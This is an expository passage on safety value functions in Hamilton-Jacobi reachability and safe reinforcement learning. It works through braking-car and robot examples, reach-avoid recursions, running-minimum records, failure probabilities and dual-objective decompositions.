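After k sweeps, a state's value is the highest minimum any policy can achieve over now and the next k steps, so its sign shows whether the system can stay safe for k steps. The braking car is a better example of this than the robot because its failure is several steps ahead. The table below follows two cars in half-second steps, both starting at 20 metres per second.

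| Distance to wall (m) | Sweep 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 | 4 | −1 | −4 | −5 | −5 |

The car that starts 20 metres away can stay safe for two steps but not three, so its value turns negative at the third sweep. Both values stop changing after five sweeps, because each car needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

Each sweep extends the horizon by one step, so the values never rise. Stopping early can therefore leave a doomed state marked as safe, but not the reverse. With n states, the values settle after at most n − 1 sweeps because minimums and maximums only select from the original margins, whereas the values of a discounted sum usually keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts.

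Without discounting, the equation has other solutions, and value iteration can converge to one of them if it starts from a different point.

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so Akametalu and colleagues run the same procedure on a grid of states. The next state usually falls between grid points, so they estimate its value as a weighted average of the values at nearby grid points.

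### Planning for the worst disturbance

Wind or another driver can change where an action leads. A cautious designer treats these influences as an opponent, called the *disturbance*, which always chooses the worst possibility within fixed limits. Akametalu and colleagues use the recursion below, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses it with the opposite sign:

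V(x) = min{ l(x), max over controls of ( min over disturbances of V(next state) ) }

The derivation still works because the lowest value of min{l(x), y} that the disturbance can cause is the same as min{l(x), lowest y}. This doesn't carry over to random outcomes, where the average of min{l(x), y} generally differs from min{l(x), average y}. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) shows the same problem for an expected maximum.

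Suppose a gust of wind can push the robot into the obstacle at B as it turns towards the bay. The worst result of turning is then −1 instead of 1, so V(A) = min{2, max(−1, −1)} = −1. State A is now doomed, although the bay is as safe as before.

The order of the maximum and minimum determines which player can react to the other. Suppose a robot meets a cart in a corridor and each must choose a side. The margin is −1 if they choose the same side and 1 if they don't. If the cart chooses second, it can always pick the robot's side, so the value is −1. If the robot chooses second, it can always pick the free side, so the value is 1. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) notes that reacting second never makes a player worse off. The recursion above gives this advantage to the disturbance, which makes the result more cautious.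 The advantage is limited because the disturbance can react to the controller's present action but can't foresee later ones.

### The equation in continuous time

A recursion with fixed time steps checks the margin only at those steps, so a fast robot could cross a thin obstacle between two checks. This gap disappears in the theory as the steps shrink to zero, but Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider it in practice.

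Let V(x, t) be the safety value over the next t seconds, and let f(x, a) be the rate at which the state changes under action a. For a short step Δt, the recursion is

V(x, t + Δt) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(x + Δt f(x, a), t) }

Subtracting the left-hand side from both terms in the brackets makes their minimum zero. The second term is then a small change in value over the time Δt. Dividing it by Δt doesn't affect whether the minimum is zero, and letting Δt shrink gives

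min{ l(x) − V(x, t), H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂t } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality*. The gradient ∇V describes how the value changes with each part of the state. H is the maximum of ∇V · f(x, a) over actions, the fastest rate at which the controller can raise the value by moving. The term ∂V/∂t is how fast the value changes as the horizon gets longer. Some papers, including the one by Akametalu and colleagues, let t run forwards to a deadline instead, which changes the sign of ∂V/∂t.

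At every state, one of the two expressions in the brackets is zero and the other is zero or positive. If l(x) − V is zero, the worst moment is now, and the value equals the present margin. If l(x) − V is positive, the worst moment lies ahead, so the second expression must be zero. Once the horizon is long enough that extending it no longer changes the value, ∂V/∂t is also zero. The best action then keeps the value constant, and every other action keeps it constant or lowers it.

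The braking car shows both cases. When it is moving towards the wall at speed v from a distance d, its safety value is d − v²/16. The car's motion lowers the value by v per second, while braking at a rate a raises it by va/8 per second. The value therefore changes at a rate of v(a/8 − 1), which is zero at the maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared and negative for any weaker braking. If the car is reversing away from the wall, the worst moment is now, so its value equals its current distance. That distance grows as the car moves, so the second expression is positive.

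The value function can have sharp corners where the best action suddenly changes, for example from steering left to steering right around an obstacle. It has no gradient at these corners, so mathematicians use a weaker definition of a solution, called a *viscosity solution*, that still applies. When there is a disturbance, H becomes a maximum over controls of a minimum over disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting equation by its usual name, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality.

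### Reaching a target without failing first

A reach-avoid problem adds a target. Let r(x) be a *target margin* that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. The trajectory's score, described earlier for the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, is

max over t ≥ 0 of min{ r(x_t), lowest safety margin up to time t }

If the system counts its arrival at the present moment, the score is min{l(x), r(x)}. If it waits until later, the present margin l(x) is still part of the lowest margin so far, so the best score is min{l(x), best next value}. The controller takes the better of the two, which gives

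V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), max over actions of V(next state) } }

Hsu and colleagues derive the same equation with the opposite signs. The inner maximum allows success either now or later. The outer minimum caps the result at the present safety margin, and the recursion applies this cap at every step between the start and the target. A single failure on the way therefore makes the value negative, no matter how good the arrival is. Hsu and colleagues call this an "overwriting" mechanism.

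In the four-state example, suppose G is the target, with r = 1 at G and −1 everywhere else. Staying at G gives V(G) = 1. At B, the inner maximum is also 1 because the next step reaches the target, but the cap lowers the value to min{−1, 1} = −1. The bay never leads to the target, so V(C) = −1, and V(A) is −1 as well. If the gap N, with its margin of 0.1, is available, V(N) = min{0.1, 1} = 0.1 and V(A) rises to 0.1.

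Without the gap, A also shows why solving for reaching and avoiding separately doesn't work. The robot can reach G by going through B, and it can avoid failure by going to C, but it can't do both. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem, where the controller only has to achieve one of two goals. The disturbance can block either goal by pushing the system one way or the other, but blocking one always lets the controller achieve the other. Looking at each goal separately would suggest that the controller loses, even though it always wins.

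Value iteration for the reach-avoid problem starts from min{l(x), r(x)}. Its values can only rise, because each sweep allows one more step to reach the target. When the gap is available, N becomes positive in the first sweep and A in the second. Stopping early therefore gives a cautious estimate, whereas for the safety value it gives an optimistic one.

In continuous time, the reach-avoid equation has an extra branch for the target. The 2014 paper by Fisac and colleagues solves it on a grid by adding two operations to each time step. After updating the values for the system's motion, the algorithm raises any value below the target margin up to that margin, then lowers any value above the safety margin down to that one. In one test, a vehicle with a speed of 0.5 had to reach a moving target while an obstacle descended at a speed of 1. The algorithm correctly found a triangular region below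 the obstacle from which the vehicle couldn't escape in time. The boundary of the computed set differed from the exact solution by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half the spacing at most.

The reach-avoid score ignores anything that happens after the system reaches the target, so a vehicle can succeed even if it arrives too fast to avoid a later crash. Sometimes the designer wants this. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a place where other traffic can see it. After that, entering the intersection is not a failure.

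If the system must also stay safe after arriving, the designer can compute the ordinary safety value and then replace the target margin r(x) with the smaller of r(x) and that value. An arrival then counts only if the system can avoid failure forever afterwards.

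## Does the value function remember a past failure?

The safety value is the minimum margin from the present state onward, so it contains no information about the past. It is easy to confuse with the minimum over the whole trajectory, which does record a past failure because no later margin can raise it once it is negative. The table covers the robot's path through the obstacle in the four-state example.

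| Step | State | Margin l | Lowest margin so far | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | G | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | G | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The minimum over the whole path is −1, but the safety value is 3 once the robot reaches G, because V assigns each state a single number regardless of how the robot got there.

Hirsch and colleagues define trajectories over all times, including those before the task begins, but their score for avoiding failure covers only the margins from the start of the task onwards. Evaluating V at a later state amounts to restarting the task at that moment, so earlier failures do not count towards the value.

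### Why the value recovers

Let V_π(x) be the trajectory minimum from state x under a fixed policy π, which need not be a good one. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) show in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the recursion holds for every policy if the policy's own action replaces the best one. With positive numbers meaning safe, this gives

V_π(x_t) = min{ l(x_t), V_π(x_{t+1}) } ≤ V_π(x_{t+1})

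The inequality holds because the minimum of two numbers is never greater than either one, so a policy's value never falls along its own trajectory. If the value rises between two steps, the minimum must have come from l(x_t), which means the margin at time t was lower than every margin after it. The value rises because the minimum no longer includes that past margin.

For an optimal policy, V_π equals the safety value V. Under any other policy, V can fall. It drops from 1 to −1 when the robot moves from A to B, because V(A) is the value of turning into the bay instead. For the policy that goes through the obstacle, V_π is −1 at A, −1 at B and 3 at G, so it never falls.

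The braking car recovers more slowly. Suppose the wall is only a line painted on the road. The car starts braking 20 metres away at 20 metres per second, with a value of −5, and stops 5 metres past the line. If it then reverses, its value rises with its margin, reaching zero at the line and 10 when the car is 10 metres back from it, but the lowest margin so far is still −5.

### Acting well without a record

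The *running minimum*, z, is the lowest margin seen so far. Updating it takes one comparison per step:

new z = min{ z, l(new state) }

Papers that measure costs instead of margins keep a running maximum. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021), for example, adds the highest cost so far to the state.

If y is the lowest margin over the rest of the trajectory, the score of the whole trajectory is min{z, y}. The controller can no longer change z, and min{z, y} never falls as y rises. A policy that maximises y therefore also maximises the score of the whole trajectory, whatever z is. The best score still available from state x is

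min{ z, V(x) }

So in a system with deterministic dynamics, a controller that only has to avoid failure can choose good actions from V alone, without knowing z. Jones and Peet contrast their approach with an earlier path-planning method that first finds a short route and then steers along it. That method came closer to the best solution when its state included information about the past trajectory, which Jones and Peet's recursion doesn't need.

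Like the recursion, the argument for ignoring z holds against a worst-case disturbance but can fail when outcomes are random. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example where the best second action depends on the first reward.

### When a second failure costs nothing

Every policy that maximises y also maximises min{z, y}, but the reverse is not true. Suppose G has a door leading back to B, and the robot has just arrived at G after scraping the obstacle, so z = −1. The whole trajectory scores min{−1, 3} = −1 if the robot stays at G, and min{−1, −1} = −1 if it goes back and scrapes the obstacle again. A controller that maximises this score could choose either. A controller that maximises the lowest future margin, y, stays at G, because y is 3 for staying and −1 for going back.

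A near miss has a similar effect. If the robot came through the gap N, then z = 0.1, and passing other obstacles at a distance of 0.1 would not lower its score further.

Nägele and colleagues rewrite the minimum as a sum of step rewards, which makes this indifference visible. The first reward is the first margin. After that, the reward at each step is min{0, l − z}, where l is the new margin and z is the running minimum before that step. On the path A, B, G, B, G, the rewards are 2, −3, 0, 0 and 0. They add up to −1, the trajectory minimum, and the second collision adds no penalty. If the second collision had a margin of −1.5, it would have lowered the sum by another 0.5.

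*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) and *Learn With Imagination* (2023) apply the same idea to costs when training policies under safety constraints. Both methods store the highest cost so far in a run and penalize a new cost only by the amount it exceeds that maximum. The first violation is still penalized, but after a severe violation, milder ones later in the same run add no penalty.

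Iwamoto (1977) proves in *The Second Principle of Optimality* that the later part of an optimal policy is itself optimal whenever the combined score strictly rises, or strictly falls, with the score of the later steps. The minimum can stay the same when the later score changes, so it doesn't meet this condition, which is also why the recursion can leave actions tied. A robot that starts at B can move back and forth between B and G forever and still be optimal, because no policy can score above −1 from B. From G, however, the same policy scores −1, while staying at G would score 3. A designer should therefore require a policy that is optimal from every state, not just from the starting state.

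Even with that requirement, the value can fail to reflect milder failures that come before a worse, unavoidable one. If a robot can't avoid a collision with a margin of −2 ten steps from now, it can scrape obstacles with a margin of −1 on every step until then without changing its value. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can collect an unlimited number of violations smaller than the largest one. This problem also makes learning harder, because an improvement that leaves the worst violation unchanged doesn't change the value of any state before that violation.

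Minimising the worst violation doesn't ensure that a system returns to safety, even when a safe return is possible. Suppose a robot is stuck at the edge of a wide obstacle, where the margin is −1, and the only way out crosses a spot where the margin is −2. Staying forever gives a minimum of −1, while leaving gives −2, so a robot that maximises the minimum margin stays in the obstacle.

Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations when a system can't avoid failure. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if the robot stays at the edge and 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 if it leaves, so it leaves. They prove that, in a deterministic system, the policy with the lowest sum returns to safety if any policy can, provided that γ is close enough to 1. In this example, γ has to be above 0.5. But leaving is the wrong choice if a collision of depth 2 would destroy the robot.

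### Depth, count and duration

The trajectory minimum doesn't depend on how long a failure lasts, how often failures happen, or when they happen. The table compares five runs that have the same margins except where they fail. The *violation* at a step is the depth of the failure, or zero if the state is safe.

| Failures during the run | Trajectory minimum | Total violation | Discounted total (γ = 0.9) |
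|---|---|---|---|
| One of depth 1, at step 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One of depth 1, at step 50 | −1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Ten of depth 1, at steps 1, 3, 5, ..., 19 | −1 | 10 | 4.2 |
| One of depth 1, lasting from step 1 to step 10 | −1 | 10 | 5.9 |
| One of depth 1.5, at step 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

The minimum is the same for the first four runs and lower for the last one. The total violation is different for one failing step than for ten, but it can be the same for ten short collisions as for one long one, and it is the same for one failure of depth 1 as for ten of depth 0.1. The discounted total depends on timing, but a collision at step 50 counts for almost nothing, which may not suit the designer.

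The result also depends on how the designer defines the cost. Yu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every failing step, however deep the failure, so the first and last runs would have the same cost. *Safe Score Matching* uses the depth of the violation as the cost, as in the table.

The better measure depends on what causes the damage. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in wind while limiting its speed, because high speed could cause excessive heating. One group of agents lost points for the highest speed during the landing, and the other for the sum of the squared speeds at every step. The first group did better at every trade-off they tested between speed and landing performance, partly because the comparison used the highest speed, which only that group had been trained to reduce. If the harm came from total time spent at high speed, the sum would be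 the more natural choice.

### Budgets for failure

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits a sum of costs. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the policy maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d:

maximise the expected sum of γᵗ × reward, subject to: expected sum of γᵗ × cost ≤ d

Unlike the minimum, the total cost increases with the number and duration of failures. But any budget above zero permits some failure. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues call this the framework's main drawback and add that choosing the budget takes tuning or prior knowledge of the task.

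In the four-state example, suppose the reward is the margin, each step at B costs 1, and γ = 0.9. The path through the obstacle has a discounted cost of 0.9 and a total reward of 25.4, while the path into the bay has a cost of 0 and a reward of 11. With a cost budget of 0.9 or more, the best policy always goes through the obstacle. With a budget of 0.5, it chooses between the paths at random, going through the obstacle in 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of runs and earning 19 on average. The robot goes into the bay every time only if the budget is zero.

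*Safe Score Matching* notes that because the budget applies to an average over all starting states and trajectories, a policy can satisfy it while individual trajectories still violate the safety condition. Yu and colleagues object that the sum also spreads the danger at one moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, and a good average distance doesn't prevent a collision. Discounting loosens the limit further. In the example above, a budget of 0.5 would allow a one-step collision in every run if the collision came at least seven steps after the start, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

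A limit on total cost allows failures only if the budget is above zero. Like the reward that is never positive, a budget of zero rules out every failure, and Ganai and colleagues use it as their safety constraint in states from which the system can avoid failure. A designer can also limit the cost of each step instead of the total. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this formulation a state-wise constrained Markov decision process.

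Like the safety value, the value function for a sum of costs does not record the past. It adds up only future costs, so it is zero at G even if the robot has just used up its whole budget at B. To enforce a budget during a run, the controller has to track how much is left. Yu and colleagues suggest adding the remaining budget to the state and using it as the margin. If a robot may spend at most one step in the obstacle, its margin starts at 1, then falls to 0 after the first such step and to −1 after the second. The remaining budget never rises, so the safety value stays negative after the robot exceeds its budget. The value reflects this past failure only because the state records it.

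### Keeping a separate record

A positive safety value is therefore not evidence that a robot has avoided failure in the past. A robot that has hit ten obstacles can still be in the safe set. An inspector who checked only the safety value at the end of each run would pass every run that ended at G, including those that went through B.

Anyone who needs the history has to store it separately. A flag that switches on at the first negative margin shows whether a failure happened, and the running minimum also shows how deep the worst one was. Counting failures, or finding when they happened and how long they lasted, requires a timestamped log.

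Logging the safety value along with the margin is useful too, because it shows when failure became unavoidable. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, with a safety value of 5, and the driver doesn't brake. The value falls by 20 per second and reaches zero after 0.25 seconds, but the margin doesn't reach zero until the car hits the wall at 1.5 seconds. An investigator could get the time of the crash from the margins alone, but would need the safety values to see that the driver's last chance to prevent it came 1.25 seconds earlier.

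A log is not enough if the failure changes how the system behaves. If scraping the obstacle damages the robot's brakes, the state must include the condition of the brakes, because it affects what can happen next. A robot that reaches G with damaged brakes is then in a different state from one with working brakes, and the value of 3 applies only to the undamaged robot.

The record also matters for deciding what the system should do after it recovers. *Safe Score Matching* chooses its aim based on the current state. It maximises reward if the system can stay safe from there, and otherwise reduces the worst future violation. A robot following this rule would return to its task as soon as it reached G. If the designer wants it to stop for an inspection after a collision, the controller needs a rule that checks the failure flag as well as the safety value.

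## When must the state carry a record of the past?

In a deterministic system, a controller that only has to avoid failure can choose good actions from the present state alone. It may need a record of the past if outcomes are random, if the task combines two objectives, or if an earlier failure has effects that the present state doesn't show.

### The average of the worst moments

Suppose a robot stands on an icy ledge E with a margin of 1. From there it slides with equal chance to the open floor at G, where the margin is 3, or into a hole H, where the margin is −1. It stays wherever it lands. The trajectory minimum is min{1, 3} = 1 in the first case and min{1, −1} = −1 in the second, so the expected minimum is

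0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The safety Bellman equation gives the wrong value here if we add chance by simply replacing the value of the next state with its average. That average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, so the equation gives min{1, 1} = 1 instead of 0.

The error comes from the open floor. The robot has already stood on the ledge, so the floor's margin of 3 can't raise the trajectory minimum above 1, but the simple recursion includes the full 3 in the average, where it offsets the hole. Capping each outcome at the present margin before averaging never gives a higher value than capping the average. The simple recursion can therefore overestimate the expected minimum but never underestimate it, and overestimating is the dangerous error for a safety value.

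Moving the average outside the minimum helps with this example:

V(x) = E[ min{ l(x), V(next state) } ]

Here E[...] means the average over the possible next states. On the ledge, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the correct value. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) uses the same arrangement in an equation for reaching a target, because its training method requires a policy that chooses actions partly at random.

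But the equation fails again if the chance event comes one step later. Suppose the ledge is wider, with a margin of 3, and a narrow doorway D with a margin of 1 comes before E. The value at E is now 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and the value at D is min{1, 1} = 1. The true expected minimum from D is still 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, because the doorway limits the good outcome to 1. The recursion misses this because the value at E already averages the 3 and the −1, so it can't limit the 3 to 1 before averaging.

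No recursion that gives each state a single number can solve this, because the expected minimum also depends on how the robot reached the state. A robot that starts on the wide ledge has an expected minimum of 1, while one that reached it through the doorway has an expected minimum of 0, although both face the same future.

### Carrying the running minimum

The repair is to make the running minimum z part of the state. Let W(x, z) be the best expected trajectory minimum for a controller that is at x and whose lowest margin so far, including the present one, is z. After one step to x′, the running minimum is min{z, l(x′)}, and the best expected score from there is W(x′, min{z, l(x′)}). Averaging over the possible next states and choosing the best action gives

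W(x, z) = max over actions of E[ W(x′, min{z, l(x′)}) ]

A run starts with z = l(x). At a deadline, or in a state the system can't leave, the running minimum can no longer change, so W = z. This recursion takes the minimum separately within each outcome and averages only the final results. For the original narrow ledge, it gives

W(E, 1) = 0.5 × W(G, 1) + 0.5 × W(H, −1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

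It also gives 0 for the robot that comes through the doorway, and 1 for the robot that starts on the wide ledge.

The record can change the best action as well as the value. Suppose the wide ledge also has a side room that the robot can enter safely and stay in, with a margin of 0.5.

| Running minimum at the ledge | Sliding | Side room | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | sliding |
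| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | side room |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | tie |

A robot with a narrow passage behind it has less to gain from the open floor, so it takes the side room.

*To the Max* (2024) applies the same fix to the highest reward along a trajectory by adding the running maximum as an extra variable, an idea it credits to 2018 work on stochastic control by Kröner and colleagues. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a learner makes several attempts and only the best one counts, the optimal value similarly depends on the state, the reward collected so far in the current attempt, and the best total from earlier attempts.

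The first row of the table also shows a weakness of the expected minimum as a safety objective. The robot accepts an even chance of falling into the hole because the open floor is so good. Taking the minimum over time prevents a later success from offsetting a failure in the same run, but averaging over outcomes still lets good runs offset bad ones. The positive value of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the robot can avoid failure.

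### Tracking the probability of failure

If the designer cares about whether failure happens and not how deep it is, there is a simpler alternative. Ganai and colleagues introduced a *reachability estimation function* in 2023, which gives the probability φ(x) that a policy ever enters the failure set from state x. Let F(x) be 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it. The probability then obeys

φ(x) = max{ F(x), E[φ(next state)] }

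This equation is exact, even though it takes the average in the same place as the simple recursion that failed. F(x) is 1 if the present state is a failure, which makes the maximum 1 whatever happens later. Otherwise F(x) is 0, and the maximum is just the average over future outcomes. It therefore never has to cap some outcomes and leave others unchanged, which was the problem with margins. The ledge has φ = max{0, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1} = 0.5, and the doorway before it has the same value.

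A controller that minimises the chance of any failure during the whole run doesn't need a record either. Once it has failed, no action can help, and until then the action with the lowest φ is best. The drawback is that a light scrape counts the same as a serious crash.

Ganai and colleagues use the estimate, φ, to balance two goals in training. They weight the reward by 1 − φ and the discounted sum of violations by φ, so at a state with a 30% chance of failure, the reward has a weight of 0.7 and the violations a weight of 0.3.

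These weights are calculated for the policy with the lowest expected sum of violations, which is not always the policy least likely to fail. Suppose one action leads to a violation of depth 1 half the time, and another always leads to a violation of depth 0.1. The policy takes the second action because its expected violation is 0.1 rather than 0.5, so φ is 1, even though the first action would reduce it to 0.5.

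Later methods estimate related probabilities. *EigenSafe* (2025) represents failure as a single state K and computes the probability of being outside K after t steps. The probability for t + 1 steps is the average of the t-step probabilities at the next state, without taking a maximum. The probability of being outside K equals the probability of having stayed safe throughout only if the system can't leave K. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses a value that never exceeds the probability of reaching the target safely. If that value is accurate, a policy with a value of 0.9 succeeds at least 90% of the time.

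### Tasks with two objectives

A controller can also need a record when nothing is random. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study two such tasks. In the *reach-reach problem*, the system must visit two targets in either order. In the *reach-always-avoid problem*, it must reach a target and stay out of the failure set both before and after it arrives. With r as the target margin, the scores are

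Reach-reach: min{ highest r₁ at any time, highest r₂ at any time }

Reach-always-avoid: min{ highest r at any time, lowest l at any time }

A robot starts in the middle of a corridor and must visit a target at each end. A fixed policy that depends only on the current state always sends the robot the same way from the middle, say left. The robot visits the left target, comes back to the middle and turns left again, so it never reaches the right target.

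The same problem arises in the four-state example when the task is to reach a target and always avoid failure. As before, G is the target, with r = 1 there and −1 elsewhere, and the gap N leads to G with a margin of 0.1. We now add a charging point T, which also counts as a target, has a margin of 3 and leads to A. The table gives the score of the whole run.

| Path so far | Into the bay (C) | Through the gap (N) |
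|---|---|---|
| Started at A | −1 | 0.1 |
| Started at T, then moved to A | 1 | 0.1 |

The robot that started at A has to risk the gap, because the bay never leads to a target. The robot that came from T has already reached a target and should go into the bay, where it has more room. Both are at A, so a policy whose only input is A must choose the wrong action for one of them.

When the robot only has to avoid failure, its future affects the score only through the lowest safety margin still to come, and raising that margin never lowers the score. When it must also reach a target, the best target margin still to come matters too. An action can raise one of these margins while lowering the other, and whether that improves the score depends on what the robot has already achieved.

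Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two variables to the state. For the reach-always-avoid problem, these are the highest target margin and the lowest safety margin so far. For the reach-reach problem, they are the highest margin so far for each target. They prove that a policy using these two variables can do as well as the best possible sequence of actions, so remembering anything else about the past doesn't help.

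### Replacing the record with simpler values

The robot needs the record to choose its actions, but the designer can compute the value of a starting state without it. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the earlier method for staying safe after arrival gives the exact value for the reach-always-avoid problem. That method solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with min{r(x), V(x)} as the target margin. In the example, V(T) = 1 and V(G) = 3, so the new target margin is 1 at both states. The value of starting at T is then 1 and the value of starting at A is 0.1, as in the table. The robot first follows the reach-avoid policy, then switches to the policy that only avoids failure.

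The reach-reach problem splits into three simpler ones. Let V₁(x) and V₂(x) be the highest margins the system can reach from x for each target on its own. The third problem is to reach a state where the following number is as high as possible:

max{ min{r₁(x), V₂(x)}, min{r₂(x), V₁(x)} }

The number is positive only if the system is at one target and can still reach the other. Suppose the door of the left room locks behind the robot. At the left target, r₁ = 1 but V₂ = −1, so the number is −1. At the right target, r₂ = 1 and V₁ = 1, so the number is 1. The robot should therefore go to the right target first.

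Sharpless and colleagues train a separate network for each simpler value alongside the one for the full task. They start the training runs for the simpler values from states that the full policy visits, because the network that only avoids failure might otherwise become accurate in a region of the state space unrelated to the target. For random policies, they take the average outside the minimum and maximum, as So, Ge and Fan did, and they acknowledge that guarantees for random dynamics need more work.

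These decompositions may not stay exact when a disturbance opposes the controller. With a single controller, the value of visiting two targets in either order equals the better of the values for the two fixed orders. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, give an example where a disturbance breaks this rule. If the disturbance pushes the system left, the system visits target 1 and then target 2, and if it pushes right, the order is reversed. The disturbance can therefore prevent either order if it is fixed in advance, but it can't stop the system from visiting both targets. The two decompositions by Sharpless and colleagues avoid this problem, and the paper proves that both remain exact against a disturbance in continuous time with a deadline.

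The same paper applies the result to a simulated drug treatment. The patient needs a certain total exposure to the drug in the blood, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. A controller that solves the ordinary reach-avoid problem raises the blood concentration quickly and reaches the required exposure before the kidneys are in danger. The drug then moves from the blood to the kidneys and exceeds the toxic level there, even if treatment stops as soon as the exposure is sufficient. The reach-always-avoid controller keeps the kidneys safe throughout. Total exposure can't be determined from the current blood concentration alone, so the model also includes the accumulated concentration as one of its three state variables.

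### Knowing when to switch

Even with exact values, a controller can put off its task forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with a system that has two states, 0 and 1, and must eventually reach 1. From 0 it can stay or move to 1. Both actions have the highest possible value, because staying now leaves the option of moving later. A policy that always breaks the tie by staying chooses an optimal action at every step but never reaches 1. Plain avoidance doesn't have this problem, because it has no task to complete.

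The paper's solution is to pursue the best score in the fewest steps, provided that the margins take only finitely many values. One version of the controller tracks the running minimum, or a timer, and switches to the next part of the task as early as possible. Another stores a single yes-or-no variable recording whether the switch has happened, and reaches the same score but may take longer. In the paper's example, the first version takes two steps and the second takes four.

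The history also matters if another controller has been in charge. Sharpless and colleagues therefore define their values for whole histories, so that the controller makes the best of whatever has already happened. They used these values to build a safety filter for complete tasks and tested it on a small drone that had to pick up a key before passing through a door. The drone completed the task with this filter, whereas a filter that considered only collisions kept it safe but failed the task. In general, a filter for complete tasks guarantees only that completion remains possible, unless the task has deadlines that prevent endless delay.

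In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) extend the decompositions to longer tasks, such as visiting several places repeatedly while avoiding failure. They split the value into a graph of simpler values and test the method on teams of drones and a four-legged robot. The usual alternative is an *automaton*, a set of states and transitions that tracks which parts of the task are complete, but automata become cumbersome in high dimensions.

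Tasks with fixed times need a different building block. Hirsch and colleagues extend the basic reachability tasks so that a system can succeed either by reaching a target before a deadline or by being in a suitable state at the deadline. If a second task begins at the deadline, its value function measures how suitable each state is. The first task's value then accounts for the second without storing the path between them.

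All of these methods depend on switching at the right moment. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert warn that the switching rules may work poorly when the values are inaccurate, as they often are in reinforcement learning. If the robot from T overestimates how safe its position is, it may stop pursuing a target too early.

### Adding a cost

Some tasks add a running cost, such as fuel. In a *minimum-cost reach-avoid problem*, the system must reach a target without failing and spend as little as possible on the way. The 2024 paper by So and colleagues converts this into a problem of reaching a target alone by adding two variables to the state:

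- f is 1 if the system has never failed and −1 if it has.
- b is the remaining budget, which falls by the cost of each action.

With positive numbers meaning success, the target margin for the larger state is

min{ r(x), C × f, b }

where C is a positive constant. This is negative if the system is outside the target, has failed at any time or has overspent. The smallest starting budget for which the system can still succeed is the minimum cost.

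Suppose the robot at A can reach G through the obstacle at a cost of 2 or through the gap at a cost of 5. With a budget of 2, the path through the obstacle ends with f = −1 and the path through the gap ends with b = −3, so neither succeeds. With a budget of 5, the path through the gap ends with b = 0 and f = 1, so the minimum cost is 5.

To find this number, So and colleagues train one policy for a range of budgets, drawing a random budget at the start of each run. For a new starting state, they then search for the smallest budget that works by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

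The one-bit flag keeps the method simple but loses information. According to So and colleagues, two policies that both miss the target can receive the same value even if only one is unsafe. A robot that can't reach G may then have no reason to avoid the obstacle. Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, which rules out the common technique of randomly varying the simulator to prepare a policy for the real world.

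### Failures that the state doesn't show

Suppose the robot that damages its brakes when it scrapes the obstacle at B eventually rolls from G into a wall, where the margin is −1. If the state contains only the robot's position, the value function assigns the same value to damaged and undamaged robots at G.

A learner that averages the outcomes of damaged and undamaged robots gets a value that is wrong for both. If one in ten robots arriving at G has scraped the obstacle, the average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6, which makes a damaged robot look safe. If the policy improves and fewer robots scrape the obstacle, the average rises, even though a damaged robot is no safer than before.

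A *failure flag*, a one-bit record of whether the robot has ever failed, separates the two cases. State G then has a value of 3 with the flag off and −1 with the flag on. The flag is enough here because the scrape always damages the brakes. If only half of all scrapes did, the flag would show that damage was possible but not whether it had happened, and the robot would need a brake sensor to detect it. If the brakes failed only after three scrapes, the state would need to include a count of scrapes.

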